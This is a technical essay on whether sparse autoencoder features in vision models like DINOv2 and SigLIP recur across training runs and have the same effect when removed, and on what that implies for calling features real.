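The low pass rate at layer 6 has several possible causes. On DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, a setting that Li used to develop the test, 41% of pairs passed, compared with 12% at layer 6. Halving the dictionary raised the rate to 70%. But Li used the same L1 penalty throughout, which left the layer 6 codes much denser, with 9% of features active on a typical token compared with 2.5% in the smaller layer 11 dictionaries. Training with a stronger penalty at layer 6 would show whether the density or the layer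 itself is responsible.

The training sets were also small. Li trained each SAE for roughly 80 epochs on 4,000 images, or about a million DINOv2 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found that language-model features kept changing with more data after reconstruction had nearly levelled off, so SAEs trained on more images might have more features that carry over. All of Li's SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty, so the pass rates for TopK and archetypal SAEs are unknown.

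### Controls

A pass would mean little if removing almost any feature changed the output in the same way. Li used three controls to check this:

- **Random decoders.** These SAEs keep their atoms at their random starting directions and learn only the encoder and biases. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed.
- **Surrogate data.** These SAEs learn from random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. None of 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP and one passed for DINOv2 layer 11. Li did not train surrogate SAEs for layer 6.
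- **Permuted matches.** The SAEs stay the same, but each feature gets the match of another feature. None of 4,608 such pairs passed, compared with 640 of 1,536 correctly matched pairs for the same features.

The permuted matches are the best control because they change only the pairing. The random-decoder SAEs differed from the trained ones in their atoms and also had two to five times as many active features. The surrogate data show that the covariance of the activations is not enough to produce features that carry over between runs.

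Li also made altered copies of the trained SAEs. In one kind of copy, Li reordered the features and rescaled their weights without changing what the features contribute, and all 640 pairs passed in each setting. In another, Li kept every atom but shuffled the encoder rows among them. None of those pairs passed, even though each atom had a perfect match.

### Predicting the result at the edited layer

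On an A100 GPU, the output test takes about 1.08 seconds per pair at DINOv2 layer 6, not counting the shared work of computing the activations. Testing all 6,144 matched pairs from two runs would take nearly two hours. Li's faster alternative, which takes about 0.01 seconds per pair, compares what the two features subtract at the edited layer.

If the features have unit-length atoms $d$ and $d'$ and coefficients $z$ and $z'$, the error at the edited layer is

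$$\frac{\sum \|z'd' - zd\|^2}{\sum z^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the atoms, and $r = \sqrt{\sum z'^2 / \sum z^2}$ is the ratio of the codes' overall sizes. The code cosine $\rho$, which is the code similarity of Suvorikova and colleagues, is 1 when the features are active on the same tokens in the same proportions. The layer rule predicts that a pair will pass the output test if this error is at most 0.25.

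If two features have equally large codes ($r = 1$) and nearly identical atoms ($c = 0.98$), a code cosine of 0.90 gives an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.98 \times 0.90 = 0.236$, so the rule predicts that they pass. A code cosine of 0.80 gives an error of 0.432, so the rule predicts that they fail.

A result by Suvorikova and colleagues helps explain why a comparison at the edited layer can predict the output. They prove that if the later layers were linear, with matrix $J$, the cosine between the two effects would be

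$$\rho \times \cos(Jd,\, Jd').$$

If the later layers were linear, they could change the angle between the atoms but not the code cosine, so two features with a code cosine of 0.8 could never have effects with a cosine above 0.8. Real vision models are not linear, so this limit is only approximate and works best for small edits.

Li compared the layer rule with a rule based only on directions. The direction rule predicts a pass if the atoms have a cosine of at least 0.96 and the encoder rows a cosine of at least 0.71. Li had chosen these thresholds on the development setting. The table gives the number of wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs:

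| | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction rule | 57 (2.2%) | 66 (2.6%) | 86 (3.4%) |
| Layer rule | 34 (1.3%) | 23 (0.9%) | 34 (1.3%) |

At layer 6, these error rates are less impressive than they look, because predicting that every pair would fail would be wrong only 12% of the time. The direction rule missed 53 of the 304 passing pairs at that layer.

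Li added the layer rule after scoring the main comparisons, so hindsight could have influenced it. Li also added the permuted matches and several other checks later. But the layer rule again made fewer errors than the direction rule on new images and on a second sample of features, so hindsight probably doesn't explain its advantage.

A comparison that Li had planned in advance was less favourable to the output test. Li checked whether the test's results on two halves of the images agreed with each other clearly better than they agreed with the direction rule. The difference reached the required size in only one of the three settings, by a single pair, and in none on new images. For most pairs, the directions alone were enough to predict the test's result.

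Codes alone also predict well. With $c$ set to 1, which ignores the atoms' directions, the layer rule made 33, 54 and 37 errors on new images, compared with 42, 27 and 28 for the full version. In trained SAEs, two features with nearly the same codes usually have nearly the same atoms too, although the definition of a feature doesn't require this.

### Close matches that fail

Li calls a match strong if both the atoms and the encoder rows have a cosine similarity above 0.7, and weak otherwise. This test is slightly looser than Paulo and Belrose's strict test because it uses only one matching. No weak match passed the output test in any of the three settings. Some strong matches also failed, including 208 of 512 at DINOv2 layer 6, 281 of 1,338 for SigLIP, and 226 of 2,016 at DINOv2 layer 11.

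Much of this failure comes from the threshold. Even if their codes are identical, two atoms with a cosine of 0.7 have a layer error of $2 - 2 \times 0.7 = 0.6$. They would need a cosine of 0.875 to reach 0.25.

Combining Li's counts shows that, at layer 6, close atoms failed far less often than merely similar ones. Of the 512 strong matches at that layer, 255 also satisfied the direction rule, and four of these failed. The other 257 pairs did not satisfy the rule, nearly all because the atoms' cosine was below 0.96, and 204 of them failed. Among pairs that satisfied the direction rule, one of 993 failed for SigLIP and 15 of 1,734 failed for DINOv2 layer 11.

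Pairs of atoms that point in almost exactly the same direction but have different effects are therefore rare in these SAEs. The bigger practical problem is that a threshold of 0.7 counts too many features as shared. At layer 6, 20% of pairs are strong matches, but only 12% can replace each other in an edit.

Matched features that fail the test may still have the same label. Li tried to label features by the COCO object outlines they overlapped, but more than nine in ten features got no label. Of the 30 failing pairs in which both features had labels, 29 had the same one. This sample is small and limited to features that follow whole objects, but it suggests that a shared label is weak evidence that two features have the same effect.

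### A pair that separates after the edited layer

In one case, the layer rule kept predicting a pass for a pair that failed the output test. Li picked eight pairs on which the rule was consistently wrong across two sets of images, then tested them on a third. Only one disagreement, at DINOv2 layer 11, was still clear. That pair's error was 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output.

Li's figures give a cosine of about 0.92 between the two edits at the edited layer and about 0.79 between their effects at the output, while their relative size barely changes. The last transformer block caused most of the separation, since the error had already reached 0.408 before the final normalisation.

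Later layers can separate two edits by amplifying the small part in which they differ. For example, two unit atoms with a cosine of 0.98 differ by a perpendicular part of length 0.20. If later layers amplify that part four times as much as the shared direction, and keep the two perpendicular, the cosine falls to 0.78. It is unknown whether this happened to Li's pair. Later layers can also bring effects closer together. Of the eight pairs, the five from DINOv2 layer 6 all had smaller errors at the output than at the edited layer.

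To save time, a researcher could accept a prediction when the direction rule and the layer rule agree, and run the output test only when they disagree. In Li's settings, this would require the output test for 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs, but 13 to 27 of the accepted predictions would still be wrong. An edit that matters should therefore get the output test even when the two rules agree.

### Replacing a feature with a mixture

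A weak match could mean that the second run has divided the feature's work among several others. Li tested this with two kinds of replacement. Greedy selection adds up to eight whole features from the second run, one at a time, as long as each brings the combined edit closer to the original. Ridge regression gives every feature in the second run a weight, positive or negative, and keeps the weights from growing too large. Li chose the features and weights on one set of images and ran the output test on another:

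| | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak matches | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Pass with greedy selection | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass with ridge regression | 2 | 4 | 11 |

Greedy selection found no feature worth adding for 86% to 95% of the weak matches, which is strong evidence against simple splitting as their usual cause. If a dog feature had split into an indoor and an outdoor one, as in the earlier example, adding the two parts together would reproduce the original exactly, and greedy selection would find them.

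It is harder to tell what the result means for Gerasimov and colleagues' proposal that, for unstable features in language models, runs share a subspace and divide it differently. Their evidence concerns the directions that the atoms span, whereas Li's mixtures must also reproduce which tokens the original feature is active on, using the same weights for every token.

The earlier example of dictionaries A and B, which both reconstruct evenly spread activations in a plane exactly, shows how much this matters. A feature in A and its match in B have an atom cosine of 0.71 and a code cosine of 0.76, which gives a layer error of 0.93. The best mixture uses the two nearest features in B. Each has an overlap of $c\rho = 0.53$ with A's feature, and because their atoms are perpendicular, the gains add up:

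$$1 - 2 \times 0.53^2 \approx 0.43.$$

The other two features in B reduce this by less than 0.01. Even the best mixture therefore fails at the edited layer, although the two dictionaries cover the same plane. The features in A and B turn on for different ranges of directions, and fixed weights cannot correct this difference.

Li's result is compatible with the two runs sharing a subspace. But even if they do, a researcher usually cannot recover the effect of a poorly matched feature by combining features from the second run.

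Greedy selection would have found two useful features in the plane example, but for the weak matches in Li's SAEs it usually found none. A rotation through many dimensions could explain this, because it can leave every feature in the second run with only a small overlap with the first-run feature. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable atoms also spread over far more than two dimensions.

Unstable features can also be important. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them had little effect on GPT-2, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in five language models whose activations vary very unevenly across directions, the 50 most important features had counterparts in other runs only 5–11% of the time, compared with 47–63% for the whole dictionary. Different runs had divided the direction of greatest variation among different features. At DINOv2 layer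 6, by contrast, the features that had matches in all four other runs reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size, in all five of Li's SAEs.

Removing groups of features would test the shared-subspace explanation more directly. A researcher could remove all the poorly matched features of one run together, do the same for another run, and compare the changes in the output. In the plane, removing all of A's features has exactly the same effect as removing all of B's, although no single feature of A matches one of B's. If groups from real SAEs had matching effects where single features did not, that would support the idea that the runs divide the same content differently. The test would need permuted or randomly chosen groups of the same size as a control, because removing hundreds of features at once might damage the output in similar ways whatever they represent.

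## What instability implies for the claim that features are real

Researchers can mean different things when they call a feature real. A feature is recurrent if it reappears in independent training runs. It is grounded if its atom points in nearly the same direction as some actual activation. It is used if removing it changes what the later layers compute. It is correct if it belongs to the one right way of splitting the activations into concepts, assuming there is one.

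A hypothetical vision model shows how a feature can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the model encodes hue as an angle in a plane, with all hues equally common. It represents watermarks along a direction that no later layer uses. It has separate directions for dogs and leashes, but the two always appear together in the SAE's training images. Gloss also has its own direction, but it only appears mixed with 24 other properties.

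| Feature | Recurrent | Grounded | Used | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hue | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watermark | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dog with leash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gloss | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Different runs can divide the hue circle at different angles, and no division is better than the others. If the training images never show a dog without a leash, every run learns one atom for the pair. If an activation is the sum of gloss and 24 other properties, all perpendicular and equally strong, the gloss atom has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ with that activation, even if every run recovers the atom perfectly.

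### From disagreement to "not real"

Instability invites this argument:

1. If a feature is real, every run finds it.
2. Another run did not find this feature.
3. So this feature is not real.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is easy to check. The trouble is with the first.

A run can miss a correct feature. In the synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, TopK SAEs missed nearly all the true atoms in the largest dictionaries. A miss should therefore count less against a feature when the method often misses correct ones. Suppose a second run finds a correct feature 90% of the time and repeats an artefact of the first run 5% of the time. A miss then multiplies the odds that the feature is correct by 0.10/0.95, or about a tenth. If the second run finds correct features only half the time, a miss roughly halves the odds (0.50/0.95).

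Several decompositions can also be equally good, as with hue. If a dictionary lacks an atom for a particular hue, that is evidence against treating that hue as one of the model's basic units, but not evidence that the model fails to represent hue.

Sometimes the data determine a subspace more precisely than the individual atoms in it. In the synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues, twenty of the atoms that generated the data lay in one plane. Separate runs recovered the plane but rarely the same atoms within it. The argument above would imply that none of the twenty were real, even though they were the only atoms in that plane that generated the data.

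Gerasimov and colleagues also recovered some of the twenty individual atoms in the plane. Each activation was a sum of eight of the 100 atoms, so about a third of activations contained exactly one atom from the plane. Subtracting the other seven, which the SAEs had learned well, leaves that atom by itself, and the team clustered these remainders. When features fail to recur, it can therefore look as if several dictionaries are equally good, even though the data favour one that the SAE has not found.

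### From agreement to "real"

The opposite argument is just as tempting:

1. Independent runs would not settle on the same feature unless the vision model contained it.
2. Independent runs found this feature.
3. So this feature is real.

Both premises can fail here. Runs that share a starting dictionary are not independent, and in Brzozowski and Chung's rabbit experiment, a shared start was enough to make ordinary TopK SAEs agree. With the rates above, recurrence between runs with separate starts multiplies the odds that a feature is correct by 0.90/0.05, or 18. If a shared start makes correct features recur 95% of the time and artefacts 90% of the time, recurrence multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

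Runs with different seeds still share an architecture, a loss function and a training set, which can lead them all to the same mistake. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular unit atoms and often appear together, each with a coefficient of 1. The L1 penalty is then 2 if the atoms stay separate, but only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, if a single unit atom halfway between them replaces both. If the two concepts rarely appear apart, the penalty favours merging them in every run, so training with more seeds will not reveal the error.

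A method can also gain stability by explaining less of the data. Convex NMF was the most stable method on DINOv2 but left 45% of the variance unexplained. Gerasimov and colleagues found a milder tradeoff on GPT-2. An L1 SAE with about 62 active features explained 83% of the variance, and 81% of its features were stable. A TopK SAE with 64 active features explained 89%, but only 52% of its features were stable. The features that the L1 SAE found may well be correct, but their high recurrence rate does not measure what it missed.

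### How well agreement tracks correctness

The best evidence on whether stable features are real comes from synthetic data, where the true atoms are known. Choi and colleagues compared agreement between runs with recovery of the true atoms, using different methods in 16 settings. Methods whose runs agreed had usually recovered the true atoms, and the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for codes.

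Some geometry explains why, and where the link can break. Let $t$ be a true atom, and suppose that two runs each learn an atom with cosine $c$ to it. The learned atoms are $d = c\,t + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$ and $d' = c\,t + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u'$, where the unit vectors $u$ and $u'$ are the directions of their errors. The cosine between the two runs is then

$$\langle d, d' \rangle = c^2 + (1 - c^2)\,\langle u, u' \rangle.$$

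If the errors are unrelated, the last term is close to zero in a high-dimensional space, and agreement is about $c^2$. In TopK's easiest synthetic setting, atoms had a mean cosine of 0.982 with the truth, which predicts an agreement of about 0.964, close to the measured 0.97.

If both runs make the same error, $\langle u, u' \rangle = 1$ and the runs agree perfectly whatever $c$ is. For example, the dog-with-leash atom has a cosine of 0.71 with the dog direction in every run and a cosine of 1 with itself across runs.

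Low agreement limits how closely two matched atoms can both align with the same true atom. Since $\langle u, u' \rangle$ cannot be less than −1, their cosine $c$ with the true atom can be at most $\sqrt{(1 + \langle d, d' \rangle)/2}$. If the matched atoms have a cosine of 0.54 with each other, they cannot both have a cosine above 0.88 with the same true atom.

Choi and colleagues' synthetic data made shared errors unlikely. They drew the atoms in random directions and chose the active ones independently, so no two concepts always appeared together and no group of atoms was confined to a plane. They also note that agreement alone does not establish recovery. The correlations compare averages over whole dictionaries, so they don't show that a recurring atom is more likely to be correct than other atoms in the same dictionary. I expect recurring atoms are more likely to be correct in their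 data, given the geometry, but dictionaries trained on real activations might share many more errors.

### Alignment with a classifier

Fel and colleagues designed two benchmarks that compare dictionaries with something known in advance. Their plausibility score uses the weights of a vision model's final classification layer. For each of the $c$ classes, it takes the atom $D_j$ that best aligns with the class's weight vector $v_i$, and then it averages:

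$$\frac{\max_j \langle v_1, D_j \rangle + \dots + \max_j \langle v_c, D_j \rangle}{c}.$$

If the dictionary contains every class direction exactly, the result is 1.

| Vision model | Atoms | TopK | A-SAE | RA-SAE, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.168 | 0.217 | 0.117 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet | 512 | 0.230 | 0.592 | 0.615 |
| ResNet | 32,000 | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |

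The archetypal SAEs are well ahead in the large dictionaries, but their starting point could explain much of the lead. An archetypal SAE with 32,000 atoms starts with all 32,000 K-means centroids of ImageNet activations as its dictionary. These centroids should often lie near the averages of single classes. Training a classifier tends to turn each class's weight vector towards the activations that distinguish that class from the rest, so the centroids should already align with the classifier before the SAE is trained.

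Starting from centroids is probably not the whole explanation. The residual that δ controls starts at zero, and allowing it to grow raised the ConvNeXt score from 0.400 to 0.558. That gain came from training, although it depended on loosening the hull constraint. The comparison needs two more rows, one for the untrained centroids and one for a TopK SAE that starts from them.

The ResNet scores are also odd because the A-SAE scored 0.592 with 512 atoms, too few for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to have its own, and hardly more with 32,000. This would make sense if the class vectors shared a large component and a few atoms matched it. Most of the score would then not reflect the recovery of individual classes.

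A correct dictionary could also score badly. Suppose the classifier recognises a rabbit by adding up nine perpendicular directions in equal amounts, each for a part such as the ears or paws. Each part's atom then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{9} = 0.33$ with the rabbit vector, so a dictionary with all nine parts would score 0.33 on this class, while one with a single rabbit prototype would score 1. The benchmark measures whether atoms resemble whole classes, but the model can also use directions that don't.

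### Finding objects in a collage

The soft identifiability benchmark comes closer to testing correctness. Fel and colleagues made twelve datasets of 2,000 images, each image a collage of four distinct objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as different gems. They passed the collages through a vision model and trained dictionaries with exactly as many atoms as there were objects. For each object they then looked for the feature and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present:

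$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\, i}\ \mathbb{P}\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big).$$

Here $y_j$ records whether object $j$ is in the image.

TopK's average of 0.81 on DINOv2, compared with 0.95 for the A-SAE, is less good than it sounds, because a threshold so high that the feature never passes it also scores well. Such a threshold amounts to always answering "absent". If all $c$ objects are equally common, each is missing from $(c-4)/c$ of the images, so this answer is right 0.56 of the time with 9 objects and 0.80 with 20. If the twelve datasets had one of each size from 9 to 20, the average would be 0.71. TopK would then have covered about 36% of the distance from this baseline to a perfect score and the A-SAE about 82%, a larger advantage for the A-SAE than the raw scores show.

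Staying close to the data cannot explain the difference. If a collage's activation is an equal mixture of four perpendicular object directions, the correct atom for one gem has a cosine of only 0.5 with any collage that contains it. The benchmark result is the strongest published evidence that archetypal SAEs find correct features, but the setting was favorable. The researchers knew the number of concepts and gave every dictionary that many atoms, whereas nobody knows the right number for DINOv2 on natural images. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a second A-SAE with different centroids would separate the gems equally well.

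### Convincing names for doubtful features

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, point out that such collages are visually simpler than real scenes, which may limit what they show about larger SAEs. They instead matched SAE features on CLIP and DINOv2 to human labels of birds and everyday objects. They then used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly.

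For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for bird photographs, larger dictionaries generally matched the labels better, up to 2,048 features. The response to the edits peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. A feature can therefore match "spotted breast" across thousands of photographs without depending on the spots, perhaps because it responds to a species that usually has them. Random activations and an untrained SAE scored near zero on the editing test, but they scored almost the same as trained SAEs on some popular interpretability metrics.

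In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked whether a description of a feature predicts where the feature is active. A captioning model describes each part of an image, and a language model proposes what the parts where the feature is most active have in common. The language model then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In a small study, these scores correlated with those of human volunteers (0.62 over 14 images).

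Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, this score did not correlate strongly with reconstruction quality, coherence or closeness to the data. On DINOv2 and bird photographs, for example, L1 atoms were farther from the data than TopK atoms (OOD scores of 0.79 versus 0.65) but easier to describe (0.35 versus 0.16).

Their six L1 dictionaries for ViT and SigLIP all had the same highest cosine between two atoms, 0.2111, even though the SAEs were trained on different models and datasets. Ten thousand random directions in 768 dimensions would have about the same maximum. The atoms probably stayed close to their random starting directions while training mostly changed the encoder. A different seed would then have given different directions, yet some of these dictionaries were among the easiest to describe.

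Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in language models. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. On the trained GPT-2, stable features got better descriptions than unstable ones. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature will recur across runs, and much weaker evidence that it is one of the model's own units.

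### Shadows and barbers

Run-to-run instability matters for two features that Fel and colleagues present as discoveries about DINOv2. Both come from a dictionary of 16,000 atoms. One is active on the shadows of dogs, and the researchers suggest that DINOv2 might use it to judge depth. The other is active on barbers but not on their customers.

Both features are probably grounded, since the archetypal SAE keeps its atoms close to the data. The stability score of 0.927 is weak evidence that these two recur across runs, because it is an average over 2,000 atoms and the runs probably shared a starting point. To test the suggestion about depth, a researcher could check whether removing the shadow feature harms a depth predictor built on DINOv2 more than removing an equally active feature unrelated to shadows.

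But a single run can be enough to show that a model's activations contain particular information. If the barber feature separates barbers from clients, then DINOv2's activations contain information that distinguishes the two, whatever other dictionaries look like. Whether the feature does separate them has to be tested on new labelled images. The images on which it is most active can show that it responds to barbers, but not how many barbers it misses or how often it is weakly active on clients.

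### The account of DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*

The most ambitious use of an archetypal dictionary is the 2025 study of DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, where Fel and colleagues base a general account of the model on 32,000 atoms from a single run. They trained linear predictors on DINOv2's activations for several tasks and ranked the features by their average contribution to each prediction. Different tasks relied on different features:

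- For classification, the top features for several classes included an "Elsewhere" feature. It is active on the parts of an image outside the object, but only when the object is present.
- For segmentation, the fifty most important features all followed the outlines of objects.
- For depth, the important features fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and to changes in fine texture.

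Hundreds of other features were active only on the registers, extra vectors in the sequence that do not correspond to any patch. These features reflected properties of the whole scene, such as motion blur or lighting.

In an experiment, masking an object made its "Elsewhere" feature disappear from the rest of the image. The feature's activation therefore depends on the object, which rules out a plain background detector, but this doesn't establish that DINOv2 itself computes with the feature as a unit.

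The contribution scores come closer to showing that a feature is used. The predictors are linear, so removing feature $k$ changes a prediction by exactly $z_k \langle d_k, w \rangle$, where $w$ is the predictor's weight vector. However, each feature's contribution depends on the dictionary. In the earlier example of dictionaries A and B in a plane, suppose that $w$ is a unit vector at 0 degrees. The prediction for the activation at 30 degrees is then 0.87. The atom at 0 degrees contributes all of this in A, while in B, whose atoms are turned by 45 degrees, two atoms contribute 0.68 and 0.18. A second dictionary for DINOv2 could thus give different "top three" features for the same predictor.

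Claims about groups of features are likely to hold up better. If segmentation depends on information about outlines, then most dictionaries that reconstruct the activations well should have outline features near the top of the ranking, even if no single one has a close match in another dictionary. The same goes for scene properties on the registers. The exact number of register-only features is much less secure, because a different run could split or merge them. To check the "Elsewhere" claim without matching any atoms, a researcher could train a second dictionary from different centroids and count the classes that have an "Elsewhere" feature among their top three.

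### Directions or regions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* also questions whether concepts are directions. Fel and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of a few points, each from a different convex region. A region's corners are its archetypes. One region might cover kinds of animal and another colours, and the activation for a patch showing a brown rabbit would be the sum of a point near the rabbit corner of the first and a point near the brown corner of the second. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each region.

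The idea that concepts are regions has a basis in how transformers work. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer then adds up the outputs of its heads. If concepts are regions, there is a limit to how "rabbit" an activation can become. Editing should move the activation towards the rabbit corner and stop there, because adding ever more of a direction would push it out of the region that real activations occupy.

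The empirical support is thin, and Fel and colleagues call it preliminary. They found that ten archetypes, fitted separately to each image, reconstruct its patches better than the SAE does. But ten points span at most nine dimensions, and PCA with nine components would reconstruct the patches at least as well without assuming convex regions. The result mainly shows that the patches of one image vary in few dimensions. Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between two activations move away from the data, while paths through neighbouring activations stay close to it. Such paths step from one real activation to the next, so they would stay close to almost any curved or clustered data.

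If the hypothesis is right, the activations alone may not show which decomposition is correct, because the paper proves that the same set of activations can generally be split into regions in more than one way. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments. An observer who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether there are two concepts with three archetypes each or three concepts with two archetypes each. The proof concerns only the shape that the activations fill, so how densely they fill its different parts might still be evidence for one answer. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers, where the separate regions may still be visible. A correct decomposition would then be a fact about how the vision model builds its activations, and no number of SAE runs on a single layer would be guaranteed to find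 it.

### What a paper may claim

A single SAE training run can support claims about what information a model's activations contain. For example, it can show that DINOv2's activations distinguish barbers from clients, if a learned feature does so on new, labelled images. It can also show that one SAE, with a given seed, learned a barber feature. It is not enough to conclude that DINOv2 has a barber concept as a separate unit, that DINOv2 has 32,000 concepts, or that another model lacks a concept because one search of one dictionary failed to find it.

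Researchers can estimate how often a feature recurs by training several more dictionaries from different starts, but the number of runs limits the precision of the estimate. A feature that appears in all of five further runs could still have a true recurrence rate of only 55%, since a feature with that rate would appear in all five about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). The rate should be for the feature in question, because the average over a dictionary can hide large differences. On SigLIP2, agreement was far higher among the atoms that contributed most than over the whole dictionary, and a barber feature is unlikely to be among those atoms. A feature that doesn't recur may still carry information, so researchers can keep that claim and drop the claim that the feature is a unit.

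Removal tests support claims that a model uses a feature. If removing a feature changes the output more than removing a comparable control does, the later layers depend on what the removal subtracts. To extend the claim beyond one dictionary, researchers need to show that the matched features from other runs have the same effect. In Li's tests on DINOv2 and SigLIP, only 12% to 70% of matched pairs had the same effect, depending on the layer and the SAE.

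A feature that recurs across independent training runs and has the same effect in each is a good candidate for one of the model's own units. It could still combine two concepts that often appear together, such as a dog and a leash. Images of dogs without leashes might separate the two, but more runs with different seeds would not.
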